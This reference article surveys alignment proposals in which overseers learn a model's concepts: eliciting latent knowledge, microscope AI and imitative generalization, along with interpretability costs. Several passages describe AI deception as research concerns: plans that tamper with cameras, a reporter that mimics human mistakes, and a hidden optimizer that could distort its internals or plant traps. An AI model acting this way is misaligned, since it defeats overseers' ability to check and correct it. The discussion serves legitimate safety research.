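# Alignment proposals that depend on humans learning a model's own concepts

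## Why an overseer might need the model's concepts

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, an overseer is a person or group who judges what a model does or proposes. This is manageable when the overseer understands the task about as well as the model does. It becomes much harder when the consequences of a model's plan depend on facts the overseer does not know, because the overseer may then be unable to tell a good plan from one that only looks good.

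Some alignment proposals would have people acquire the model's knowledge instead of trusting its answers. These include microscope AI, imitative generalization, and several strategies from a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. All of them depend on how much effort it takes a person to learn what the model has already learned.

### A plan that nobody can check

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building protects a diamond with sensors and actuators that combine in ways too complicated for a person to manage, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos,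 another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted video should rate well. This arrangement can't distinguish actions that keep the diamond safe from actions that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, because both result in footage of a diamond on its pedestal.

More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour installing them but don't rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also see something unstable in adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

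The predictor offers hope because it could not forecast the footage correctly after tampering unless something in its computation tracked the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this latent knowledge and uses the word "know" informally. Roughly, a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation varies reliably with that fact and improves the model's predictions. This usage implies nothing about consciousness.

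Developers could train the model to answer questions about what it knows. They would attach a question-answering component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it on cases where people are confident of the right answer. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is blatant. But two different reporters would get perfect marks on these cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, which covers the whole training set because the trainers picked cases people could judge. They differ only when the footage misleads people. If people label some of the data wrongly, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues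 do not claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that nothing in such data rules it out.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) continues work on the question-answering route. It describes the problem in the same terms and cites earlier experiments that recovered truth-related information from language models' internal states without direct supervision. Its own method trains a model under many levels of oversight quality, in the hope of drawing out what the model has learnt about an ideal evaluator.

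### Concepts, ontologies and the inside of a network

A concept is a category or variable, such as "diamond" or "interest rate", that a person or model uses to describe and predict the world. The full set of concepts a person or model uses is its ontology. Two ontologies can represent the same facts in different ways. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person tracks the diamond with a single variable whose values include "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and then choose the person's value that matches its location.

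The model's concepts may not include the ones people care about, or may not build up to them in any simple way. This is called ontology mismatch. ARC's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Some later work sets this difficulty aside to make progress elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises the problem with causal influence diagrams (graphs of how variables, decisions and goals affect one another), assumes that developers and agent agree on the variables from the start. It lists as a limitation that nobody has said what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the model.

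Finding out which concepts a model has is a research problem in itself. A neural network computes with layers of simple units called neurons, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that training adjusts. The values the neurons take for a given input are called activations. Neurons don't come with labels for what they represent, and a single neuron is a poor unit of meaning because it often responds to several kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that each track one recognisable thing and may spread over many neurons. A feature is the closest thing in a network to a concept, but it may not match any concept that people already have.

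This search belongs to interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. It has two main styles. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a human concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Sharkey and colleagues look to reverse engineering for concepts that people lack, since the concept-based style requires researchers to have the concept already.

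There is also evidence that networks and people often represent things differently. Image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide when a person would go by its shape. Some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A model trained on small-scale arithmetic learned a method that researchers understood only after reverse-engineering it. Models also predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, which people cannot do unaided. Some of these cases are of more interest to an overseer than others. The fingers matter to the classifier only because of how the fish were photographed, so learning that "concept" would mislead someone about fish. A protein model, however, presumably represents something true about proteins that biologists would like to know.

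### Reporting in human terms, or learning the model's terms

Suppose the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that uses an obscure fact about transistors to corrupt the camera system's memory under conditions that look innocuous to a person. The overseers know nothing about the physics involved.

The overseers could try to make the model report in human terms. They ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, an honest reporter answers "no", and they reject the plan without learning about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, because it seeks true answers only to questions that people already understand. Alternatively, the overseers could learn the model's concepts, studying the transistor effect until they can see for themselves that the plan corrupts the memory. They would then not need to trust the model's report about the diamond, but safety would depend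 on how well they learn.

The proposals examined here take the educational route:

- In microscope AI, as Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, presents it, people train a predictive model, study what it has learnt with interpretability tools, and use that understanding to make decisions themselves.
- Imitative generalization is a search for the change to people's picture of the world that best improves their predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible in advance.
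- The strategies for improving human understanding in the report by Christiano and colleagues would extend what people know, with the help of AI, until they can correctly label cases that would once have fooled them.

The last of these also partly follows the other route, because the better labels are meant for training an honest reporter.

An overseer need not learn everything alone, and two schemes for giving them AI assistance recur in the literature. In amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the assisted person's answers. The improved model then helps with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger notes that the idealised end point is an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which can solve a problem as long as people can keep breaking it into easier ones. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of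 a question before a human judge, in the hope that weighing arguments is easier than settling the question from scratch. Christiano and colleagues loosely describe both schemes as splitting a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until a person can evaluate the smallest directly. An "overseer" may therefore be a person with many AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues expect imitative generalization to require such help, since a proposed change to someone's picture of the world could be too large to read in a reasonable time.

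### Discovery cost and learning cost

Mathematicians worked towards calculus for much of the seventeenth century before Newton and Leibniz turned separate methods for finding tangents and areas into a general technique. Their successors needed more than another century to make it rigorous. A student today learns to differentiate in a few months.

The work of those generations was discovery effort, the labour or computation needed to find a concept for the first time. The student's few months are learning effort, the time and work a person needs to acquire a concept that someone or something else has already found. If machine concepts resemble calculus in this respect, an overseer could keep up with a model without repeating the work that went into it. If they do not, teaching overseers the model's concepts may not be feasible. How the two kinds of effort compare as models improve is discussed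 after the proposals.

Christiano and colleagues give a more extreme version of the contrast, in which aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the program and a computer to run it on. Working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. If people could inspect the code as it runs, they might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. These figures are guesses, and Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with them. They want an account of how people would recognise that a match was correct.

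With a trained network, developers have already met the discovery cost by training it. What remains is the price of getting the concept from the network into people's heads and putting it to work there. It helps to divide that price into four parts, a division that is this reference's own:

- finding the concept inside the model;
- putting it into a form that people can take in;
- teaching it to them;
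- using it on new cases.

The arithmetic model that Sharkey and colleagues mention shows that finding a model's concept, expressing it, teaching it and using it can differ in difficulty. The model's task was modular addition, which works like a clock face, so nine plus five makes two. A person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. The network had instead learnt a method based on the Fourier transform, which in effect treats each number as an angle and adds numbers by combining rotations. Finding this took skilled researchers some effort, because they had to work backwards from the network's parameters and activations. Expressing it clearly was easier because mathematicians already had the language for it. Teaching it to someone who remembers school trigonometry should not take long. But a person using it by hand would be far slower with sines and cosines than with ordinary subtraction, and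 would gain nothing.

Teachers and textbook writers have already done most of the work of finding and explaining the concepts of calculus, so the student mainly has to study. No textbook explains a neural network's concepts. A concept may already be there in the network, but researchers may not know what they are looking for or when they have found it. They need to find and express the concept only once for a given model, but each new overseer has to learn it, and an overseer who relies on it has to apply it every time a decision calls for it.

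### What "competitive" means

A safe method is competitive if it performs nearly as well as the unsafe method it would replace and costs little more. Competitiveness comes up often in this literature because of a worry about incentives. If systems that choose incomprehensible plans prove very effective, Christiano and colleagues expect strong pressure to build them, and fear that someone will deploy one despite the risk. A safe alternative that cost many times more would do little to prevent this.

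They set a strict standard, comparing a proposed method with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would otherwise train. They ask that the safe version need only a small amount of extra computation, ideally an amount that grows more slowly than the benchmark's computation. The safe version should also run about as fast as the benchmark and do the original job about as well.

Hubinger separates two questions that this standard combines. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

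Both questions apply to a method that relies on human learning, which requires more than computation. Finding a concept, expressing it and teaching it are mostly part of preparing an overseer, and they add to what a developer must spend before the system is useful. The effort of using the concept affects performance. If an expert needs an hour to apply a concept that the model applies in a second, the method may still suit a handful of important decisions a year, but it could not replace a system that makes thousands of small ones a day.

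## Microscope AI: learning from a model instead of deploying it

In microscope AI, people use a predictive model only to study it, and they act on what they learn instead of having the model take actions.

The idea reached alignment researchers in November 2019, when Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) At the time, Olah led an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI. Hubinger said the whole post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate". Olah added that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI" and that the idea owed a great deal to the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

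Olah saw four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, and he ranked microscopes as the least important. The other three were auditing models for faults before release, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving feedback during training on how a model reaches its answers.

### From prediction to human decisions

In an earlier essay, Olah compared visualising a network's internal representations to looking through a telescope. An astronomer learns something about the telescope that way, but much more about the stars. A network can only predict its training data well by picking up regularities in that data, so someone who understands the network should learn about those regularities too.

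Hubinger's 2020 overview divides microscope AI into two steps, training the model and then studying it. Developers also use interpretability tools during training to verify that the model only predicts and does not pursue goals. The 2019 post allowed for an automated system to act on the insights, but the 2020 overview mentions only human decision-making.

Suppose developers train a model on medical records to predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease. In ordinary use, a clinic would enter a patient's record and get an estimate of their risk. Researchers using the model as a microscope would treat its predictions mainly as evidence that it had learnt something worth finding. They would look for the features behind those predictions, and might find one that responds to a particular combination of blood proteins. They would then have to work out what the combination meant, check it against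 other patients and explain it to doctors, who would decide what to do about it.

Alignment researchers call a system built to answer questions an oracle. Olah uses Google Translate to illustrate how an oracle differs from a microscope. The oracle version gives people translations, while the microscope version would be an interface to everything about language that the software had implicitly picked up while learning to translate. The commenter Gurkenglas added that developers must somehow give an oracle an incentive to produce useful answers, whereas people read a microscope's knowledge directly. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a microscope also needs training, which likewise rewards good answers to some question, such as which word comes next. On his account, the difference lies in what people do with the model after training. If so, calling a model a microscope does not make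 its training safe.

### Two claims to safety

The simpler claim is that with microscope AI, nobody deploys an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Olah thought AI safety researchers had accepted too readily that someone has to build agents. He considered agents more accident-prone than predictors, at least when developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions.

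In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes attributed the safety advantage more specifically to the model not predicting the consequences of its own outputs. A system that never predicts how people will react to its outputs cannot be trying to manipulate them. Agents cannot have this property, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its motor settings will do. A microscope could have it if people built the interface for reading the model themselves, separately from the training objective. Byrnes thought interpretability tools were about as good an interface as any, but hoped they would come to reveal causal relationships as well as single features, so that people could use them for planning.

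The other claim is that people examine the knowledge before they use it. Anyone who looked inside the fish classifier would notice that it relies on anglers' fingers, which someone who saw only its answers might never discover. But this protection is limited by how well the inspector understands what they find. A doctor who accepts the protein combination because the researchers vouch for it is trusting the researchers, who are themselves trusting the model if they accept the combination because it predicts well.

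As a further precaution, Gurkenglas suggested telling the model almost nothing about the world outside its task, so that it could not tailor an attack to human beings. Byrnes replied that this might make the model safer but would make it much less useful. For example, researchers could not learn what causes Alzheimer's from a model that knows nothing about people.

### The understandability curve

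Olah sketched a graph of how easily people can understand models as the models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for example, predicts an outcome by adding up weighted inputs, so a person has only one number per input to read. Understandability then drops because, according to Olah, models of middling strength lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. In his sketch, understandability recovers as models get stronger and their concepts become crisper. He had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

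He expected this recovery to continue until models reached roughly human performance. After that, he guessed that models would become harder to understand again, because they would start using concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien, with no close counterpart in human thought.

Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go far better than any person, would sit on the graph. Olah, who called his answer "wild speculation", supposed that the program must have concepts that human players lack, but hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He pictured the downward slope in general the same way, with concepts that would be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them but would take more and more effort to understand, which in this report's terms is a rising learning cost.

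The shape of the curve is a particular problem for microscope AI. Around the peak, a model's concepts resemble the ones people already have. A microscope could still reveal new facts in familiar terms, such as an unnoticed link between a diet and a disease, but it would not add much to people's concepts. Most of what people could not have worked out for themselves lies further along the curve, where models become harder to understand. Interpretability that works up to the peak and a little past it may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is safe to release, but learning from a model that is well ahead of people requires interpretability to work at the far end.

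For microscope AI to work with alien concepts, researchers must still be able to find them, which is more likely if Olah is right that they stay crisp. People must also be able to learn the concepts in months or years, because one that takes a lifetime to learn would come too late to inform near-term decisions. Finally, the concepts must be useful to people thinking at human speed. A rule that helps only when someone weighs ten thousand variables at once would do little to improve a doctor's predictions, even though it would improve the model's.

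Hubinger thought the second fall might result only from assuming that the human overseer works unaided. An overseer with AI assistants might keep the curve rising or at least level. This could work well if the assistants teach the overseer by breaking an alien concept into steps a person can follow. The reply would be weaker if the assistants understood the concept themselves and passed on only a verdict, because the overseer would again have to take answers on trust.

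Other readers doubted the evidence for the curve. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, noted that the claim about human-like concepts rested on image classifiers, and that nobody could say with confidence how those networks constructed their apparent concepts. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Olah's team had made progress by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, but Filan did not expect this to scale. Olah had already conceded that the work might stall on language models, very large models or systems that plan. But he noted that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models, and he worried about critics changing their standard for success.

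Olah pictured interpretability as faithfully translating a whole network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel's source code. Wei Dai asked how this could be possible when networks work with continuous quantities and readable code is mostly discrete. Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity, answered that a faithful translation was one that could replace the original network without any loss of accuracy, and that people understand plenty of numerical algorithms. Dai had also asked whether anyone had tried this on a toy network of about a hundred neurons. Goh said the team was working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

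Some later evidence fits the rising part of the curve. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model as in a smaller model, so the stronger model's concepts were more general. These features represented ideas such as smallness and oppositeness. The finding provides little evidence about what happens after the peak.

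Filan proposed Go as a test of microscope AI. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years and had changed how people played. Players used them as oracles, studying their moves and the winning chances they gave. As far as Filan knew, though, nobody had learnt anything new about Go from looking inside the programs, and he could not tell whether this was for lack of trying. Researchers have since had some success with chess, teaching grandmasters concepts taken from inside AlphaZero.

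### The pull of agents

Olah himself agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He mostly accepted the argument in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act will tend to outperform those that only give people information. A company whose staff must study a model and learn from it before making a decision will lose ground to one that lets its model make the decision.

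He had seen a small version of this in his own field. His team spent a long time studying InceptionV1 and found neurons clustered in one place that detected curved three-dimensional surfaces. This suggested that adding neurons there might help the network detect curvature. Meanwhile, other researchers added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

The 2019 post describes two ways microscopes might still be used. Machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding more, which Olah thought possible and was trying to encourage through *Distill*, a journal he had founded. Alternatively, the leading group of AI developers might be far enough ahead of its rivals to use the slower method for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe. Both depend on how developers behave towards one another, and better interpretability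 tools alone would not bring either about.

Hubinger's 2020 assessment is more favourable in places. He saw little trouble with the training competitiveness of the predictor itself, because predictive language models were already doing well, but he didn't know how hard it would be to extract what they had learnt. He called performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest question mark. Microscope AI would not help with tasks that need fine motor control, and, like any method that relies on human judgement, it suits work that depends on a few important decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research, better than work that requires many small ones. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people. People could also use what they learn to safely build other systems for the tasks that microscope AI can't do.

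Under that last suggestion, microscopes would be a way of learning how to build safe agents, so they would need to be practical only for a limited period and a limited range of questions. They would not have to replace agents across the economy.

### An optimizer inside the predictor

A model could be harmful to study even if it is never deployed. Training could produce a predictor that contains an optimizer, a system that searches through possible options for ones that score well by some standard. If that standard differed from what the developers wanted, the optimizer might shape the model's predictions, or the internal structures that researchers read, in ways that score well by its own standard.

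Hubinger mentions a theoretical reason why a predictor trained to perfection might contain deceptive optimization. Christiano has argued that the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones, is "malign". Roughly, some short programs would describe whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might realise that someone was relying on the program's output and distort it to their advantage. Hubinger adds that the argument relies on a limit no real computer can reach, and that practical approximations could be completely fine.

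His remedy is to watch for optimization during training and stop if any appears. But good prediction may require some optimization. A model that can identify the best move in a given position, or predict what a sensible person would do next, presumably has to search for good moves or actions in some form. Developers would need to exclude such questions, find a way for the model to answer them without searching, or establish that the search is safe. They would also need tools that could detect an optimizer before it became able to hide from them.

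Byrnes half-jokingly imagined training the model in an underground bunker, on encrypted data, then cutting the power, digging up the computer and inspecting the result. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left traps on its hard drive for whoever read it. This far-fetched scenario shows why the two steps of microscope AI are hard to separate. People can't safely learn from the model's internals until they know that nothing in them is meant to mislead, and checking that already requires understanding the internals considerably.

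### What it costs to read a model now

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing gives some idea of the human effort involved. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a language model's computation on a single prompt. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which more interpretable components approximate parts of the original network. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They group features with similar meanings into supernodes and test the resulting explanation by altering the original model's activations.

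When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The method also uncovered things that questioning the model did not. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but the graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

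A trained researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, and usually understood the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting further checks. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that prompts of only tens of words took a few hours to analyze, and warned that even then the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. If the effort grew only in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take several hundred hours.

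Researchers spent those hours finding and expressing concepts. Learning the concepts took almost no time, because everyone involved already knew that Dallas is in Texas. With an alien concept, researchers would not know what to call the feature they had found, and they would then have to learn the concept. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, doubted that people could keep in mind all the relevant parts of even one pass through the network, though AI systems might be able to.

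The same research bears on Hubinger's plan to rule out optimization. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku started the second line of a couplet, it already had features active for words that could end the line, and these influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The team had expected the model to improvise its rhymes. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Choosing a rhyme in advance is harmless, but it involves weighing alternatives and working backwards from a goal, so a check that rejected every model containing any such process might reject most of the capable ones.

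By 2026 researchers had begun to automate the slowest manual step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built a pipeline that traces a circuit, clusters its parts into supernodes and describes each cluster in ordinary language. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from a handful of texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

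Patel and colleagues compared automatically made supernodes with human-made ones by giving a language model a supernode's description and asking it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged there. The model was right 67 per cent of the time for human-made supernodes and 81 to 83 per cent for automatic ones of similar size, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The two kinds scored about equally on a similar test with passages of text. The pipeline also found the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

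These results are encouraging, but they cover only one step on one small model, Gemma 2 2B. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. A language model did the judging, so the scores don't show whether a person would learn more from the automatic groups. A trial of open-ended exploration gives a better sense of where human effort would go once annotation is automated. The pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and a second language model narrowed them down to ten, but the researchers still had to decide which of those were worth knowing about, and they found two interesting.

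### How much understanding to aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for ambitious interpretability research that would produce the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI. This check-up would probably reveal a model's weaknesses, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he feared there might not be that much time, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

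Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, researchers had found about 3 per cent. His main evidence of practical value was an exercise in Olah's auditing use, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams diagnosed it, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei also mentioned that interpretability could help people understand the patterns that models find in DNA and proteins, which is closer to a microscope, but this was a secondary point in an essay about safety checks.

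In late 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind lowered its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team planned to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a later safety goal. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

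Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more elaborate techniques. A few months earlier, he had told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through, if they also used other safety methods. In the same interview, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

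Nanda's standard would affect the two steps of microscope AI differently. People who want to learn from a model can tolerate gaps, because a biologist who recovers one useful concept about proteins has gained something even if a thousand others stay hidden. Gaps matter much more when people are verifying that a model contains no dangerous optimizer, since the optimizer may be in the tenth they don't understand. If complete understanding is out of reach, microscope AI looks more plausible for doing science with models that people have other grounds to consider safe than for handling models they have reason to fear.

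A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the new approach will crowd out understanding altogether. Studying a network's internals takes work that prompting does not. If both are judged by the same score, the projects that improve it will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay adds that tools for putting activations into words may improve neither the score nor anyone's understanding, because the words can describe reasoning that never took place. This is a serious worry for microscope AI, which aims to make people better informed. Benchmarks of a model's behaviour would not measure that, so someone would have to test the people, as the researchers who worked with AlphaZero did with chess grandmasters.

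## Imitative generalization: searching for knowledge that people can use

In microscope AI, researchers first train a network and then see whether people can learn from it. Imitative generalization makes human learning part of the training. It searches through possible bodies of knowledge and scores each one by how plausible people find it and how accurately they predict when they use it.

Christiano (2020) proposed the scheme in *Learning the prior*. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version, based on their joint work at OpenAI, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She warned that it had enough serious open questions to be more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

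### The trouble with a network's prior

A prior is a judgement of how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone checks it against the data. Every learning method needs something like this, because many patterns fit any set of data equally well but can disagree about new cases. Nobody chooses a neural network's prior, which depends on technical details such as which patterns training reaches most easily. Christiano thought the result was very different from what a person would believe after learning from the same data.

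Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. Both "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half" fit these photographs perfectly. A network could learn either description. A person who had never heard of huskies would choose the first, because they know that breed names refer to animals rather than their surroundings.

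In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described a more serious problem than mislabelled dogs, in which a model reasons about its own training and gives whatever answers will score well. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault, it could outscore an honest model by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. She saw no good reason to trust that a network's built-in prior would favour the honest model.

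### Putting knowledge between the data and the people

Christiano reached his proposal by starting from an easy case and making it harder. Let D be a set of questions x, each with a known label y, and let D* be a set of new questions without labels. For example, D might hold forecasts from the last few years, and D* questions about the years ahead. If both sets are small, a person can study D and answer the questions in D* without machine learning. If only D* is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn to imitate them on the rest.

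The problem is hard when D has perhaps billions of examples, far too many for anyone to read. People could still answer questions from D*, but their answers would ignore almost everything that could be learned from D. The *Summary for the Alignment Newsletter* of Christiano's post gives this as the reason it isn't enough to train a network on D and then adjust it to match human answers on D*.

Christiano's solution is to give people some background material, which he calls z, and have them take it as true while they answer. In a simple version, z is a few pages of forecasting rules, assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People make two kinds of judgement about it. The human prior over z is how plausible they find the material before seeing how well it fits D. The likelihood, P(y | x, z), is how probable they consider the label y for the question x if everything in z is true.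 The search then looks for the z that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every pair in D. Logarithms turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum. Each term is zero at best, and a more negative number means a less plausible z or a worse fit.

Barnes sets out four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and how plausible various labels are given a candidate. Developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement. Since few people can put a number on such things, they compare pairs and say which is likelier.
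2. A computer searches for the z with the highest total, consulting the imitators instead of the people.
3. As the search moves on to new kinds of z, people judge some of those as well, and developers retrain the imitators on the new judgements.
4. People receive the winning z and use it to label a sample of D*. A final model learns to imitate these labels and then labels the rest of D*.

Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. The computer goes through all of D, as a person with unlimited patience might otherwise have done.

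### Keeping each model on familiar ground

Machine learning is most dependable when a model is used on cases from the same source as its training data. The scheme tries to keep every trained model within this condition. The imitator of the prior is used only on the kinds of z that people have recently judged, and the imitator of the likelihood is used on questions from D together with those same candidates. The final model is trained on a random sample of D* and used on the rest. People take the risky step from D to D* themselves, when they apply z to a new question. If developers doubt one of the final model's labels, they can ask a person with the same z to check it.

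This gives only limited protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a model that learns from N human answers and then has to answer 10N more questions. If it gave a catastrophic answer at random about once in 10N questions, it would probably get through training unnoticed and do damage later. Hubinger agreed. Christiano accepted that the scheme guarantees good answers only on average and that developers would need other methods to catch rare failures. He still considered it progress, because without something like it developers couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. He also confirmed, in reply to another reader, that the final model would be as easy to fool with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a classifier) as today's image classifiers.

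*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a critique from a research training programme, adds that "the same source" is an idealization. The world changes between training and use, and a capable model might detect the date, or detect that developers could no longer modify it. The critique also quotes Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter summary, making the similar point that a model with an incentive to answer as people would might still seek power, and imitate people only while that was useful to it.

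### The match with Bayesian updating

By Bayes' rule, the probability of z after someone has seen the data D is P(z | D) = P(D | z) P(z) / P(D). The denominator is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is most probable. If the examples in D are independent given z, then P(D | z) is the product of their likelihoods, and taking the logarithm of P(D | z) P(z) gives Christiano's objective. The z that maximizes this objective is therefore the one that people would consider most probable if they could study all of D and update their beliefs perfectly.

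A commenter asked Barnes why developers should collect priors and likelihoods when they could ask people for their conclusions directly. She answered that people can't draw conclusions from data they can't read. But they can supply priors and likelihoods in small pieces, and a computer can combine them over the whole of D.

Choosing the single most probable z discards information about how uncertain people should be. Christiano wanted z itself to express uncertainty, for instance by treating all values between 2 and 3 as equally likely for a disease's reproduction number. Barnes's appendix replaces the prior term with a penalty for how far the beliefs in z depart from people's initial beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. She writes that the result matches a correct Bayesian update. *Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that the concrete procedures proposed so far could produce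 anything but a single best z, and the example below uses that simpler reading.

### Huskies, snow and a black box

Suppose the labellers know about dogs in general but not about breeds, and the search compares three candidates for z. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate z | Log prior | Log likelihood on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | −20 | −100 | −120 |
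| "A husky is a picture with white pixels below" | −40 | −100 | −140 |
| "Copy the output of this neural network" | −50 | −60 | −110 |

The "wolf-like dog" and "white pixels" descriptions fit D equally well because all its huskies are on snow, so the prior decides between them. With natural logarithms, a gap of 20 between their log priors means that people consider the wolf-like description nearly 500 million times as plausible as the white-pixels one. If these were the only candidates, the labellers would receive the wolf-like description and use it to label a husky on grass in D* correctly. The final model would learn from their labels, so it would not have to infer whether snow matters.

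In the AXRP interview, Barnes raised the possibility of a hypothesis that does very well on D, which is simply to copy a big neural network's answers. People find this an odd thing to believe about dogs, so it starts 30 points behind the wolf-like description. But the network has learned details of ears, coats and muzzles that no single sentence conveys, so people who copy it label D much more accurately. The hypothesis therefore gains 40 points on the wolf-like description and beats it by 10.

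To label D*, the labellers follow z and write down the network's output. If the network relies on snow, it will mislabel the husky on grass, and the labellers can't tell that anything is wrong. The final model then learns to imitate the labellers, so the developers end up with a copy of the network whose prior they didn't trust, and its labels appear to have human approval.

Developers could try to get people to assign lower priors to black boxes. In the example, the network scores below the wolf-like description if the network's log prior is below −60. But the prior counts only once, while every example adds to the size of the log likelihood. With twice as many similar photographs, the log likelihoods would be −200 and −120, and the network's log prior would have to be below −100. With billions of examples, hardly any finite penalty would be enough. Developers could forbid unreadable candidates,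 but the best readable one would then label dogs less accurately than an ordinary network, so the scheme would not be competitive.

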